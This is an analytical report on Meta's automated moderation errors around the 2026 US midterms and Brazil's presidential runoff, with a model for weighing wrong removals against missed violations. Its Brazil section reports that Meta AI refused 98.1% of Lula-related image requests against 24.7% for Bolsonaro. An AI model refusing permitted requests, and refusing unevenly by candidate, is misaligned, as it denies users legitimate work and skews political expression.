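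Most of these times come from a letter the No Kings Coalition (2026) sent to Zuckerberg two days later. Deccan Chronicle, also citing the coalition, reports that full access returned at 5:33 p.m.

The page was invisible for about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not use it for more than four hours. A follower who looked at 4 p.m. would have seen a page that seemed to be working but had no new posts since lunchtime.

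The coalition and Meta disagree about why the page was restored. The coalition says Meta ignored its team for about 90 minutes and restored the page only after a public backlash. Meta says an automated review reversed the suspension after about an hour, and that sorting out the administrators' access took longer. If Meta's timing is right, the reversal came about half an hour before the coalition saw the page return, though "about an hour" may be imprecise.

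### Meta's two explanations

On Saturday evening Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, apologised and said that accounts which "post, share or comment at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems. His wording closely follows Meta's spam rule. The organisers replied that in the 24 hours before the suspension they had posted "only a handful of times" and streamed live video to thousands of people (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

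On Sunday Stone gave a different explanation, saying engineers had found that the main trigger was reading pages, not posting. A tool built on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had been loading pages in bursts, and Instagram's security system flagged the account as a bot. Stone said the rate had "sharply increased" that day, which suggests the tool had previously run more slowly without getting the account suspended.

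Meta's change of story is weak evidence of a cover-up, although it made people suspicious. A spokesman who guessed on Saturday and heard from the engineers on Sunday would have made the same two statements. The second explanation is also more specific, so the coalition should find it easier to contest by checking whether anyone on its team was using such a tool. In its letter, written the day after Stone's second statement, the coalition didn't mention Claude, but called Meta's public comments insufficient and asked for the enforcement logs. Mekić had to sue X under EU law to get comparable logs. In *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, Carbonaro (2026) presents the coalition's remark that the explanation did not "add up" as a reply to the Claude account, but Legum's fuller quotation shows that the remark was about the "high-frequency" explanation.

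The coalition also asked whether Meta had been in contact with the Trump administration about the protests. Five Democratic senators asked the same on 22 October, and CREW (2026), a government watchdog group, filed requests for official records. When Legum asked Meta, the company referred him to Stone's second statement without answering the question. The question is reasonable because Meta gave $5 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and, in 2025, took down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago at the Justice Department's request. But neither fact is evidence about this suspension, and nobody has shown that the administration was involved. Meta denies deliberate interference, according to McSherry (2026) in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*.

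### What would have prevented the suspension

If Meta's second explanation is right, no software judged what the coalition had written. Better training data, a higher threshold for hate speech or a model that understood satire would not have prevented the suspension, and Meta's new language-model reviewers would not be to blame.

The system may have been right that the traffic was automated, because a Claude tool was reading Instagram. The mistake was the penalty, since Instagram could have slowed or blocked the tool's requests and left the page up. A hijacker could have sent false polling information to all the account's followers, and that risk could justify briefly suspending logins. It is a much weaker reason to hide posts that the coalition had published before the bursts of reading began.

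Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, argued that Meta's explanation suggests it can't tell legitimate political activity from bots, according to the Greenwich Free Press article *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity*. His criticism fits the first explanation better than the second. If volunteers had been posting quickly, the system would have mistaken people for software, but Meta later said it had detected real software and punished the account using it. As more campaigns use AI tools to follow what people are saying, security systems will also have to distinguish harmless tools from harmful ones.

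### The claim that Meta suppressed other posts

The coalition also said it had received reports that No Kings and early-voting content "was inaccessible, restricted, or seemed suppressed" across Meta's platforms. The one specific example in its letter was that #NoKings stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, while the coalition's account was down.

Meta's explanation doesn't account for the disappearance of other people's posts from the desktop hashtag page, since suspending one account should remove only that account's posts. Instagram has hidden a political hashtag by mistake before, when an outsourced worker put #AlAqsa on a blocklist. But the desktop page could also have failed for a technical reason, and anyone trying to suppress the protests would presumably have wanted to hide the hashtag in the phone app too.

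The public evidence consists of users' reports, which the coalition did not count or publish with its letter. A useful test would have compared #NoKings with unrelated hashtags over the same hours, as a study of TikTok's January outage did using recipes for comparison. Without such a test, the claim is possible but unproven.

### Angie Nixon's outreach page

Ten days later, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an account that Senate candidate Angie Nixon's campaign used to reach Latino voters. Nixon, a Democratic state representative in Florida, was running against Ashley Moody, the Republican appointed to fill Marco Rubio's seat. The account disappeared on the evening of Tuesday 27 October, a week before the vote, while the campaign was posting from Nixon's rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community.

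*Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?* (Ferguson, 2026) says Nixon reported that it was back an hour later. The 50501 Movement, another protest group, said the outage lasted "well over an hour".

In its notice, Instagram said that the account, "or activity on it", did not follow the rules on account integrity. That wording could refer to anything from the account's identity to the speed of its posts, so it doesn't show which system suspended the account. Instagram gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the election. Wallace reported on election night that Meta blamed an error in its systems.

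A campaign that posts rapidly from a rally on a secondary account could easily resemble a spammer, so an automated mistake is plausible. But Meta's explanation for the No Kings suspension may not apply here, because nothing suggests Nixon's team was using a tool like the one Meta blamed on 17 October. The 50501 Movement linked the two suspensions, which is understandable so close to an election, but two mistakes in ten days are not surprising from a company that disables billions of accounts a year.

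### Cross-check and the missing account

Meta already has a programme, called cross-check, intended to prevent some of these mistakes. Meta keeps lists of accounts that would be especially damaging to restrict wrongly. When software flags something on a listed account, a person reviews the case before Meta acts.

On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board said it was unclear why No Kings accounts were not in the programme, since it allows Meta to designate important civic groups. The coalition had organised national protests before, so Meta could have predicted that its account would be busy on 17 October.

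Listing the account might not have been enough, however. The Board's statement doesn't specify whether cross-check covers network-security systems as well as content decisions. If it does, reviewers have to be available on a Saturday afternoon and decide within minutes, because a hijacked account can do a lot of damage before they act. Delay causes a different problem for content decisions, because a listed account's post stays up during the review even if it breaks a rule.

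Cross-check also protects only the accounts on its list. Meta could list every Senate candidate's main account and still miss a page like "Latinos Con Angie". The volunteer with the "vermin" caption would have no chance of being included. The coalition asked Meta how the programme treats Trump and his allies compared with civil-society groups, and requested a guarantee that a person would review every automated action against midterm-related content within an hour. Such a guarantee would cover small accounts too, but it would require far more reviewers, and Meta would first have to identify which of its millions of daily removals concerned the midterms.

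A one-hour limit would have done little for the coalition unless it also covered logins. According to Meta, a review cleared the page after about an hour, but the administrators waited about three more hours to log in.

### The Oversight Board's demand for election metrics

In the Board's statement, the co-chairs described "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's election work, citing the No Kings suspension and the restrictions on President Lula's accounts in Brazil. They said that at politically tense times Meta both suppresses legitimate political speech and leaves up content that undermines elections. They wanted its enforcement to be transparent and consistent.

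The co-chairs thought Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error, and its election staff should have resolved it much faster. They thought the Brazilian problem should have gone to an internal team of expert reviewers. They also warned, citing the Board's earlier cases, that wrongly removing political speech before a vote can discourage people from taking part in politics in ways that Meta cannot undo. They asked for automated tools that take account of language, nuance and political context. Such tools would help with slogans and satire, but would do little to fix a system that measures how fast an account loads pages.

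The demand for public metrics is more relevant to No Kings. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to build a framework for measuring whether its election work succeeds and to share the results. The co-chairs said that four years later, Meta still cites activity figures, such as the number of ads stored or accounts removed. Those figures don't distinguish good enforcement from bad. The No Kings suspension would add one to the number of accounts removed, but it would have counted as a failure if Meta tracked how many political accounts it wrongly restricted and how long it took to restore each one.

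The statement came only three days after the suspension and is not a ruling. The co-chairs were still asking why the error had happened, so they did not independently confirm Meta's explanation.

Two days after the Board, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, made a similar complaint about the whole industry. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) assesses the policies, public commitments and features of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. It calls the midterms the first US election in which every major platform had AI built in, from chatbots to content moderation. Its central finding is that platforms have disclosed little about how these AI systems work, how they are tested, or how far they have replaced human oversight.

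ISD also found that platforms had cut back professional fact-checking and their trust and safety teams in favour of crowdsourced and automated systems. It accepts that these systems can work at greater scale, but calls relying mainly on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". The report examines preparations, not outcomes, so it can't show whether these changes caused more wrong suspensions in 2026. Outsiders could not find out either, because platforms in the United States don't have to share their data with researchers, whereas vetted researchers in the EU have a legal right to it.

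### Errors on the other side

Sherrod Brown, another Democrat and a former senator running again in Ohio, had reported in September that half of his Facebook ads stopped running over a weekend, shortly before early voting began. He wrote in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands* (Brown, 2026) that his campaign was "still not entirely sure why", so moderation may not have been the cause. The message was about his fundraising, which gave him a reason to stress the damage.

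These three cases don't establish that Meta's errors fell mainly on Democrats. Even if errors affected both sides equally often, three cases would all fall on the same side one time in four. The cases also weren't selected at random. Legum lists further mistakes affecting critics of Trump, including Albanian protesters against a resort planned by his son-in-law and ads for a critical documentary about Elon Musk. He was writing about Trump's critics, so he would not have listed a Republican whose page disappeared for an hour. Meta publishes no count of wrongly restricted campaign accounts for either party, and it is unclear from the public record whether conservative accounts suffered similar errors in this campaign.

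On 26 October, fourteen state attorneys general asked Meta when it had learned of the No Kings suspension, whether a person had been involved in it, and whether Meta's systems had affected other genuine election accounts, according to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026). They set a deadline of 29 October, as did the five senators.

Little new evidence seems to have emerged since the vote. Meta does not appear to have published the logs the coalition requested or replies to either letter, and it did not respond to Wallace's questions on election day.

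## Brazil's electoral court and Meta in the 2026 election

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which runs national elections and judges disputes about them, could demand the kind of information that American organisers could only request. It began questioning Meta during the presidential campaign, after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro.

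| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 October | Lula's campaign files its petition |
| 15 October | The court orders Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day |
| 19 October | The court gives Meta 24 hours to prove that it has complied |
| 25 October | Lula wins the runoff |
| 10 November | The court fines Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million) |

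Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze issued the equal-treatment order alone, and a majority of the court backed it the next day, according to Kusumoto's *TSE forma maioria para determinar que Meta não interfira em conteúdo* (2026). The court's 19 October demand for information from Meta followed a missed 72-hour deadline, according to Correio do Brasil's *TSE exige informações da Meta sobre campanhas eleitorais* (2026). Gemin's *Igualdade* (2026) reports that the court also threatened to double the daily fine to 1 million reais.

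### What the fine punished

The court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for answering late and incompletely, and did not find that it had deliberately favoured Bolsonaro. *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões* (Alves, 2026) breaks the fine down into 500,000 reais a day for three days, from 17 to 19 October, and 1 million a day for six days, from 20 October to the day of the runoff.

During the campaign, Bellizze had ordered 17 measures to make Meta explain its actions, according to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026). He complained that Meta replaced the court's deadlines with its own, filed some reports in English, and gave aggregated data and general statements that were hard to check. All the judges agreed with him. The delay cost Meta little, because the fine of 7.5 million reais equals about four minutes of its revenue.

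Macia (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* that Bellizze said a finding of deliberate bias would need "robust proof" of intent, produced in the appropriate proceeding. Bellizze refused to punish Meta for an offence against the dignity of the court or to raise the fine to 10 million reais.

O Dia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões nas eleições* (2026) reports Bellizze's view that Meta did not guarantee equal treatment of the campaigns. The court had told Meta to prove equal treatment, and Meta failed to do so. That failure does not establish bias, because a company that treated both candidates identically but kept poor records could also have failed.

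### Which complaints concern automated moderation

Lula's campaign combined very different problems in one case. Meta attributed some of them to regulatory compliance, according to ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026). If courts ordered any of the restrictions, those were not errors of automated moderation, even if the rulings were mistaken.

The restrictions on ad accounts are much closer to the Instagram suspension of No Kings. Meta blamed some of the campaign's problems on strict anti-fraud measures. A campaign that sharply increases its spending in the last weeks before a vote can look like a thief using a stolen ad account. Restricting the account leaves its posts online but stops the campaign from paying to show them to more people. If the campaign had broken no advertising rule, these restrictions were false positives that wrongly suppressed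 political speech.

Two worldwide faults in early October did not involve moderation software judging posts or accounts, if Meta described them correctly. One froze the view counts on Instagram Reels in more than 100 countries while people continued to see the videos. Like the zero counts on TikTok in January, this could wrongly convince a campaign that it had lost its audience. The other fault stopped advertisers for a day from using one of Meta's tools to turn existing Instagram posts into ads. This limited what campaigns could publish and would have hurt whichever campaign used the tool more.

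Meta also did not suppress comments that its software mistranslated. Wallace gives the example of "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!"), which the software translated as "Flávio future president!!", reversing its meaning. Most Brazilian voters could read the Portuguese original, so the mistake probably misled few of them.

The largest measured difference between the candidates was in image generation. According to a document Meta filed with the court, its chatbot, Meta AI, refused 98.1% of requests for images related to Lula and 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro. The refusals limited what people could create but didn't remove posts or restrict accounts, so they weren't automated moderation in the usual sense.

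Meta traced the problem to a loophole involving generic first names combined with electoral numbers, which voters enter to choose a candidate. Some users could no longer generate images of Lula, while images of Bolsonaro remained available for another day. If Meta meant to refuse images of both, the software worked for Lula but mostly failed for Bolsonaro, and if it meant to allow them, nearly every refusal about Lula was wrong.

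A one-day delay can explain the figures only if most of the Bolsonaro requests came while the loophole was open. If the chatbot refused none of them during that time and 98.1% afterwards, about three-quarters would have had to come before the loophole closed to produce an average refusal rate of 24.7%. That could happen if users shared the trick and hurried to use it. Macia gives neither the dates nor the number of requests. Bellizze accepted that Meta had acted to reduce the difference, but said the company had not proved that it treated the candidates identically.

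Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, also complained that Meta had allowed ads paid for from abroad and negative ads made with AI. If those ads broke the rules, Meta had missed violations. Ferraro said Meta had stopped recommending posts favourable to Lula. Meanwhile, Meta's software recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, although the electoral court had ruled such recommendations illegal. Meta's public statement of 16 October didn't explain why the software did this. If the ban applied to both candidates' channels, the remedy was to stop recommending Bolsonaro's, since recommending Lula's would also have been illegal.

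### An error "only for one side"

Meta denied favouring either candidate and said that each incident had "a direct and documented explanation". The same day, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on leaked internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that technical faults and the limits of the company's algorithms had stopped Lula's accounts from promoting certain posts. Engineers insisted that the causes were system failures and automated errors.

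The messages indicate that the restrictions were real, but they also support Meta's explanation of them. Engineers writing to colleagues have less reason to protect the company's image than a press office does, although whoever leaked the messages may have chosen which ones to pass on.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that the errors differed by candidate, which in their view undermined Meta's explanation. Ferraro made a similar point at the November hearing, saying that Meta called everything an error but did not explain why "the error was only for one side". This is a good argument against any claim that one general breakdown affected both campaigns equally. It is a weaker argument for intent, because technical errors can easily differ by candidate. For example, an engineer might block one candidate's name a day before the other's without meaning to treat them unequally.

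Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too, but Wallace doesn't report what it complained of. If the complaint was justified, the errors affected both sides, though they could have affected one much more often than the other. Both campaigns also had an interest in presenting themselves as victims.

In a filing of 6 November, Meta criticised outside surveys that had found bias in what its platforms distributed. Richter (2026), in *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas*, reports Meta's objection that the surveys ignored differences between the campaigns' digital strategies. Meta also said the surveys overlooked repeat views of the same videos. These objections are fair, since a campaign that publishes more short videos may reach more people without any favour from the platform. Meta supplied its own reach data to contest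 the accusation, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz ao TSE que não favoreceu Flávio Bolsonaro em 2026* (2026). But total reach can't settle the matter either, because a popular candidate could have the larger audience and still lose part of it to wrongful restrictions.

### How to test for unequal errors

Investigators could separate random error from unequal treatment only with a complete log of the automatic restrictions on both campaigns' accounts. The log would have to show which system imposed each restriction, what triggered it, and when it began and ended. Independent reviewers would then set aside the restrictions that courts had ordered and decide which of the rest were wrong.

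They would also need to know how much each campaign published. If one campaign submitted 4,000 lawful ads and had 40 wrongly removed, while the other submitted 1,000 and had 10 wrongly removed, the first would have four times as many grievances even though the error rate was 1% for both.

Next, the investigators would group the errors by cause. If a single fault blocked all 40 ads, counting it 40 times would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. (The hourly view counts in the TikTok study caused the same problem.) If faults affected the two candidates at random, five independent faults would all hurt the same candidate about one time in 16. But that calculation requires a full list of faults, and Lula's campaign had no reason to look for those that hurt Bolsonaro.

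The two campaigns had few official accounts, so a useful test would include supporters' accounts. Investigators could match pro-Lula and pro-Bolsonaro accounts by age, size, posting speed and advertising, then compare how often Meta wrongly restricted each group.

Testers could check the translation and image tools more simply by sending the same text twice at the same moment, changing only the candidate's name. Commenters could call Lula a "presidiário" too, since he spent 580 days in prison on convictions that the Supreme Court later annulled. If the software also presented him as a future president, the fault was in how it handled the word. If it made the mistake only with Bolsonaro's name, the name affected the result, possibly because of the software's training data.

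How quickly Meta corrected its mistakes also matters. Suppose anti-fraud software wrongly blocked each campaign ten times, and Meta lifted the first campaign's blocks after an hour and the second's after a day. The error rates would be equal, but the second campaign would have lost 24 times as many hours of advertising.

Even a large and consistent gap would not prove intent. BSR found unequal effects on Arabic speakers in 2021 without finding intentional bias. To show that somebody at Meta wanted to hurt Lula, investigators would need records of who changed which settings and why, and messages from that time. Lula's government had made platforms more liable for illegal content, which might suggest a motive but wouldn't show that anyone acted on it.

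Outsiders cannot run most of these tests. The court kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms confidential as trade secrets. Lula's campaign may see the other documents Meta filed to show compliance, but can consult some of them only at the court, without taking copies.

### Human review within two hours

The most specific remedy required a person at Meta to review any automated restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours. EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) describes the review as court-ordered, and Meta listed it among 17 measures it said it had taken.

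Under cross-check, a person reviews a case before Meta acts, but in Brazil the restriction took effect first. This makes sense for suspected fraud, because a thief who controls a campaign's ad account can spend its money while reviewers deliberate. An honest campaign loses little if mistakes are rare, since one two-hour block is less than 1% of the last ten days before a vote. If the system made the same mistake every day, the campaign would lose about 8% of its advertising time, so Meta would also have to fix the cause.

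Meta's reviewers could meet the two-hour deadline and still make the wrong decision, and no published figures show how often they met it or how many restrictions they lifted. The rule was practical because it covered so few accounts, but it did nothing for ordinary posts or for anyone outside the presidential campaigns. The volunteer with the "vermin" caption would still have depended on Meta's usual appeals.

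### The prosecutors' suit

According to Jornal de Brasília's *MPF apura moderação de conteúdo da Meta e do X* (2026), federal prosecutors opened a separate inquiry into Meta and X on 14 October, after more than 1,000 reports of blocks affecting other users, and gave the companies five days to explain suspensions and removals during the election period. A week later, the prosecutors filed a civil suit against Meta in the federal court in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state.

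The prosecutors' suit against Meta cites more than 1,000 cases of disproportionate moderation. They ask the court to make Meta restore suspended accounts and have people review its decisions, with a penalty of 500,000 reais per account if it disobeys (Nery, 2026, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*). The suspended account holders include students, journalists and social movements (Maia, 2026, *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes*). The prosecutors also want a ban on blocks decided only by algorithm, and damages for the harm to the public.

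Much of the evidence came from campaigners. Oliveira (2026), in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições*, traces the suit to a complaint by four organisations, including the digital-rights group CTRL+Z, which said Meta had blocked content supporting Lula or criticising Bolsonaro. His news agency had already reported that pro-Lula groups were accused of terrorism. If these were ordinary campaign groups, Meta made the same kind of mistake as X, whose software treated a Dutch activist's news link as possible child abuse material.

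But the collection has the same limits as Human Rights Watch's cases about Palestine. CTRL+Z was publicly campaigning against Meta's conduct in the election, so Lula's supporters were more likely to hear of the campaign and send reports.

According to CTRL+Z's *#MetaAssumeEsseBO* (2026), Meta told prosecutors that it had automatically blocked 206,910 items between 1 and 5 October, a period that included the first round of voting on the 4th. CTRL+Z says prosecutors found that Meta gave no individual justification for many of the blocks, and that it had classified some of the content as terrorism or child sexual exploitation. Failing to explain a removal is unfair to the user, but the removal itself may still have been correct.

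The total averages about 41,000 items a day. Meta was removing more than 5 million a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, so the Brazilian figure seems low for such a large country and probably covers only some kinds of content. It also doesn't separate political posts from the rest. About 50 people working eight-hour days could check every item once at 100 items an hour, the speed Tonneau and colleagues assumed for reviewers. Reviewing every automatic block of spam would take far more people, so the cost of the ban the prosecutors want depends heavily on what it covers.

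On the day they filed the suit, federal prosecutors sent Meta a recommendation outside court. They asked the company to give a specific reason for each removal, have people review posts about demonstrations, restore wrongly blocked content, open a free appeals channel and pay for an independent audit of its algorithms. They also sought a public apology on Instagram, shown to every Brazilian user. Meta had 48 hours to say whether it would comply.

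### Open cases and the election result

After the fine, the electoral court is still examining whether Meta favoured a candidate and has set no date for a final ruling. By mid-November, Meta faced 11 cases there over suspected algorithmic interference, false content and compliance with campaign rules, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026). In one action, Lula's campaign asked the court to disqualify Bolsonaro's ticket, citing the conduct of Meta and X.

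On the day of the fine, the federal police opened an inquiry, ordered by a Supreme Court judge, into possible foreign interference in the election. It will cover possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms, including suspicions about Meta. There appears to have been no ruling by early December on the prosecutors' request to restore the suspended accounts.

Nobody has shown that Meta's errors affected the result. Lula, who said the errors had hurt him, won with 51.8% of the valid votes, but he might have won by more without them. Estimating the effect would require knowing how many voters missed his posts or ads because of wrongful restrictions, and how many of those voters would have changed their vote or turned out after seeing them. Meta could estimate the first number from its records, but the second would require experiments with voters.

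## How many wrong removals to accept near an election

Meta could have avoided every automated restriction on the Brazilian campaigns by switching off its moderation software, but fraud, threats and false voting information would then have stayed up. A platform that moderates automatically has to accept some wrong removals and some missed violations, and how many of each it should accept depends on how much harm they do.

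### The break-even threshold

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. If the platform leaves the post up, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed violation. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong removal. Removing the post does less harm on average only when

p × cost of a missed violation > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong removal.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

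threshold = cost of a wrong removal ÷ (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed violation).

If a wrong removal does four times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for removal is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a missed violation does three times as much harm as a wrong removal, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. In 2023, Meta cut its threshold for hiding comments in the Palestinian territories from 80% to 25%. If its scores were accurate, it went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as a third as bad.

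The threshold also determines how many mistakes the platform accepts among the most doubtful removals. Among these, it accepts one wrong removal for every four correct ones at a threshold of 0.8, and three wrong removals for every correct one at 0.25. The overall share of wrong removals is lower because many removed posts score well above the threshold.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 break a rule. A campaign can quickly make them inaccurate. Suppose that in an ordinary week 500 posts score 0.8, and 400 of them break a rule. In the last week before the vote, many more people quote a candidate's insult to condemn it, and the number of legitimate posts with that score rises from 100 to 400. Now only half of the posts that score 0.8 break a rule, so a platform that considers a wrong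 removal four times as bad as a missed violation should leave them up. The software still scores them 0.8, and the platform won't notice the change unless people check a fresh sample.

Nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does, either. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, a law review article, cites the American judge Antonin Scalia's complaint that weighing such different interests is like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. She thinks the complaint is overstated, because anyone who writes a rule about speech already weighs interests, openly or not. But a platform that fears fines for missed violations may weigh the harms differently from the public. If a wrong removal harms the public four times as much as a missed violation, but a missed violation harms the platform three times as much as a wrong removal, the platform will choose a removal threshold of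 0.25 when the public would be better off with 0.8.

The formula also treats each mistake as a separate event, although software that misclassifies a slogan in one post may do so in every post. Suppose a slogan appears in 10,000 posts, each with a score of 0.9. The expected number of wrong removals is 1,000 whether the errors are independent or there is a 10% chance that all 10,000 removals are wrong. But if wrongly removing every post is more than ten times as harmful as wrongly removing a tenth of them, the formula understates the expected harm in the second case.

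### As the vote approaches

Election day is the deadline for fixing both wrongful removals and missed falsehoods. A call to vote is useless if a platform restores it the day after the election, and a false polling date that spreads on the last day can do harm that no correction will undo. According to *Elections Best Practices Guide Part 1* (2023), direct interference with voters generally happens while polls are open or just before, and platforms may be unable to check a claim in time. Its example is a false claim that voters must use a blue pen.

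These missed violations are dangerous. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test in which the group submitted 15 Portuguese ads containing election disinformation to Facebook, then stopped them from running. Facebook accepted eight and held the other seven for an identity check because they seemed political. It rejected none of them for its content. Amnesty chose the ads, so the result isn't a general error rate. In the United States, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) warned that new electoral districts and changes to election law had left voters confused about where and how to vote, which makes false instructions more dangerous.

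Near an election, a lower removal threshold is justified only if the harm from leaving up violating posts grows faster than the harm from removing legitimate ones. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. Which harm grows faster depends on the type of post.

Suppose that losing a legitimate post for all the remaining days before a vote does 4 units of harm, and that leaving a false claim about voting uncorrected for all of them does 6. Each harm is proportional to the share of the remaining days affected. An appeal takes six days, while a correction reaches the claim's readers in one. The last column is for a rule against insults, where a missed violation always does 1 unit of harm because the harm is unrelated to the vote.

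| Days left | Cost of a wrong removal | Cost of a missed false claim | Threshold for false claims | Threshold for insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

For false claims, the harm from a wrong removal and the harm from a missed claim both rise fivefold between 30 and 6 days before the vote, so the threshold doesn't change. The platform should still hire more reviewers, because each mistake they prevent would now do five times as much harm. After day 6, an appeal can no longer succeed before the vote, so the harm from a wrong removal has reached its maximum. The harm from a missed false claim keeps rising, so the threshold falls. For insults, the threshold rises as the vote approaches.

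The volunteer's "vermin" caption, removed nine days before the vote, would return after a six-day appeal for the last three days. If appeals took one day, wrong removals would do less damage, and the threshold for false claims would be 0.40 throughout. Faster appeals therefore let a platform act against more violations, but they help only people who appeal. If the author never appeals, the harm from a wrong removal is 4 from the start, and the threshold with 30 days left is 0.95.

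### Errors against campaigns

A simple count of mistakes gives an error against a campaign account the same weight as an error against any other account. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts that would each have reached 200 people, the people who wrote them lose 200,000 views in total. If it wrongly suspends one campaign account on a day when ten videos would each have reached 50,000 people, the campaign loses 500,000 views. The suspension does more damage but counts as one error, while the removals count as 1,000. A suspension also stops the campaign from answering attacks or telling supporters that a rally has moved.

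Errors should also fall evenly on the candidates, because voters choose between them. Suppose one platform wrongly hides 2% of both candidates' posts, while another wrongly hides 2% of one candidate's posts and none of the other's. If the candidates post equally often, the second platform makes half as many mistakes and would score better under the break-even formula, but it gives one candidate an advantage over the other.

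Evenness between candidates is therefore a separate condition. The sensible way to meet it is to fix the errors against the disadvantaged candidate first, although a platform could also meet it, absurdly, by wrongly hiding more of the favoured candidate's posts. Even equal error rates may affect parties unequally, since a small party that rarely appears on television depends more on its social media accounts.

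### The case for fewer wrong removals

When platforms sent their human moderators home in early 2020, EFF asked them to keep the extra automation temporary, explain removals and make appeals simple. EFF praised YouTube for giving strikes only when it was highly confident of a violation, and Twitter for using only temporary suspensions. Both measures reduced the harm from each mistake, though they didn't make the software more accurate.

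The group's best argument is the fall in successful appeals. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook's hate-speech removals more than doubled to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended its tools to more languages. Successful appeals fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600, according to *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*. They fell because some appeals took longer and others went unanswered with nobody to handle them, not because Facebook had become far more accurate. EFF concluded that many more wrongly removed posts had probably stayed down. An emergency can increase both the number of wrong removals and the harm each one does.

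EFF also warned in 2020 that emergency rules tend to outlast the emergency, and the extra automation did outlast it. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that York and McSherry cite, allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. That would rule out a very low threshold, but they give no number. A platform that followed this standard strictly would switch off weak classifiers in neglected languages, and without enough reviewers it would then leave threats up in those languages.

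EFF accepts that automated moderation can spare human moderators from disturbing material and might become more precise. In October 2026, McSherry said perfect moderation at scale is impossible but argued that powerful platforms must still try to get reasonably close when political participation is at stake.

### The case for emergency measures

Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared to accept more wrong decisions for a limited time. Fox Business' *Facebook deploys aggressive measures to combat election unrest* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company planned to slow the spread of viral posts and lower the threshold for suppressing inflammatory ones. It had used the tools in Sri Lanka and Myanmar, and would use them in the US only in "dire circumstances" such as violence.

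Facebook's *Preparing for Election Day* (2020) describes another safeguard, a system that flagged posts of any type that were likely to go viral so the company could review them. Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020) reports that during the vote count, the company temporarily demoted election misinformation and limited the distribution of livestreams that might relate to the election.

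The argument for such measures is that a false claim of fraud can spread during a count faster than reviewers can assess it, and that demotion does less damage than removal. A fixed end date also limits the total harm. The limits on livestreams show the weakness of these measures, because a stream can relate to an election without breaking any rule. Someone broadcasting a peaceful crowd outside a counting centre could have lost most of their live audience, with no way to recover it later.

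Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* still allows "limited, proportionate, and time-bound" measures, including extra demotion of posts that may not break its rules. Meta would not count these demotions as mistakes, so its precision figures can't show how much legitimate speech such measures affect.

Leaving violations up can also restrict speech. *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, Khan's report to the UN Human Rights Council, lists disinformation, hate speech and platforms' retreat from their safety commitments among the threats to free expression during elections. A candidate who stops posting because of threats has also been silenced, even though no platform removed her posts. Any estimate of the harm from missed violations should include that lost speech.

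The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that platforms set up dedicated election teams and prepare to respond quickly to incidents that could affect turnout or the result, while protecting freedom of expression. They don't set an acceptable error rate. The guidelines are best practice rather than binding rules, but a platform that doesn't follow them must prove to the Commission that its own measures work equally well, according to the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería.

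That burden of proof could push platforms towards removing more, because it is much easier for a platform to show that it acted against 50,000 false posts than that it was right to leave 50,000 doubtful ones up. The Commission asks for a review after each election, with a public version open to feedback. These reviews could correct this if they also counted wrong removals.

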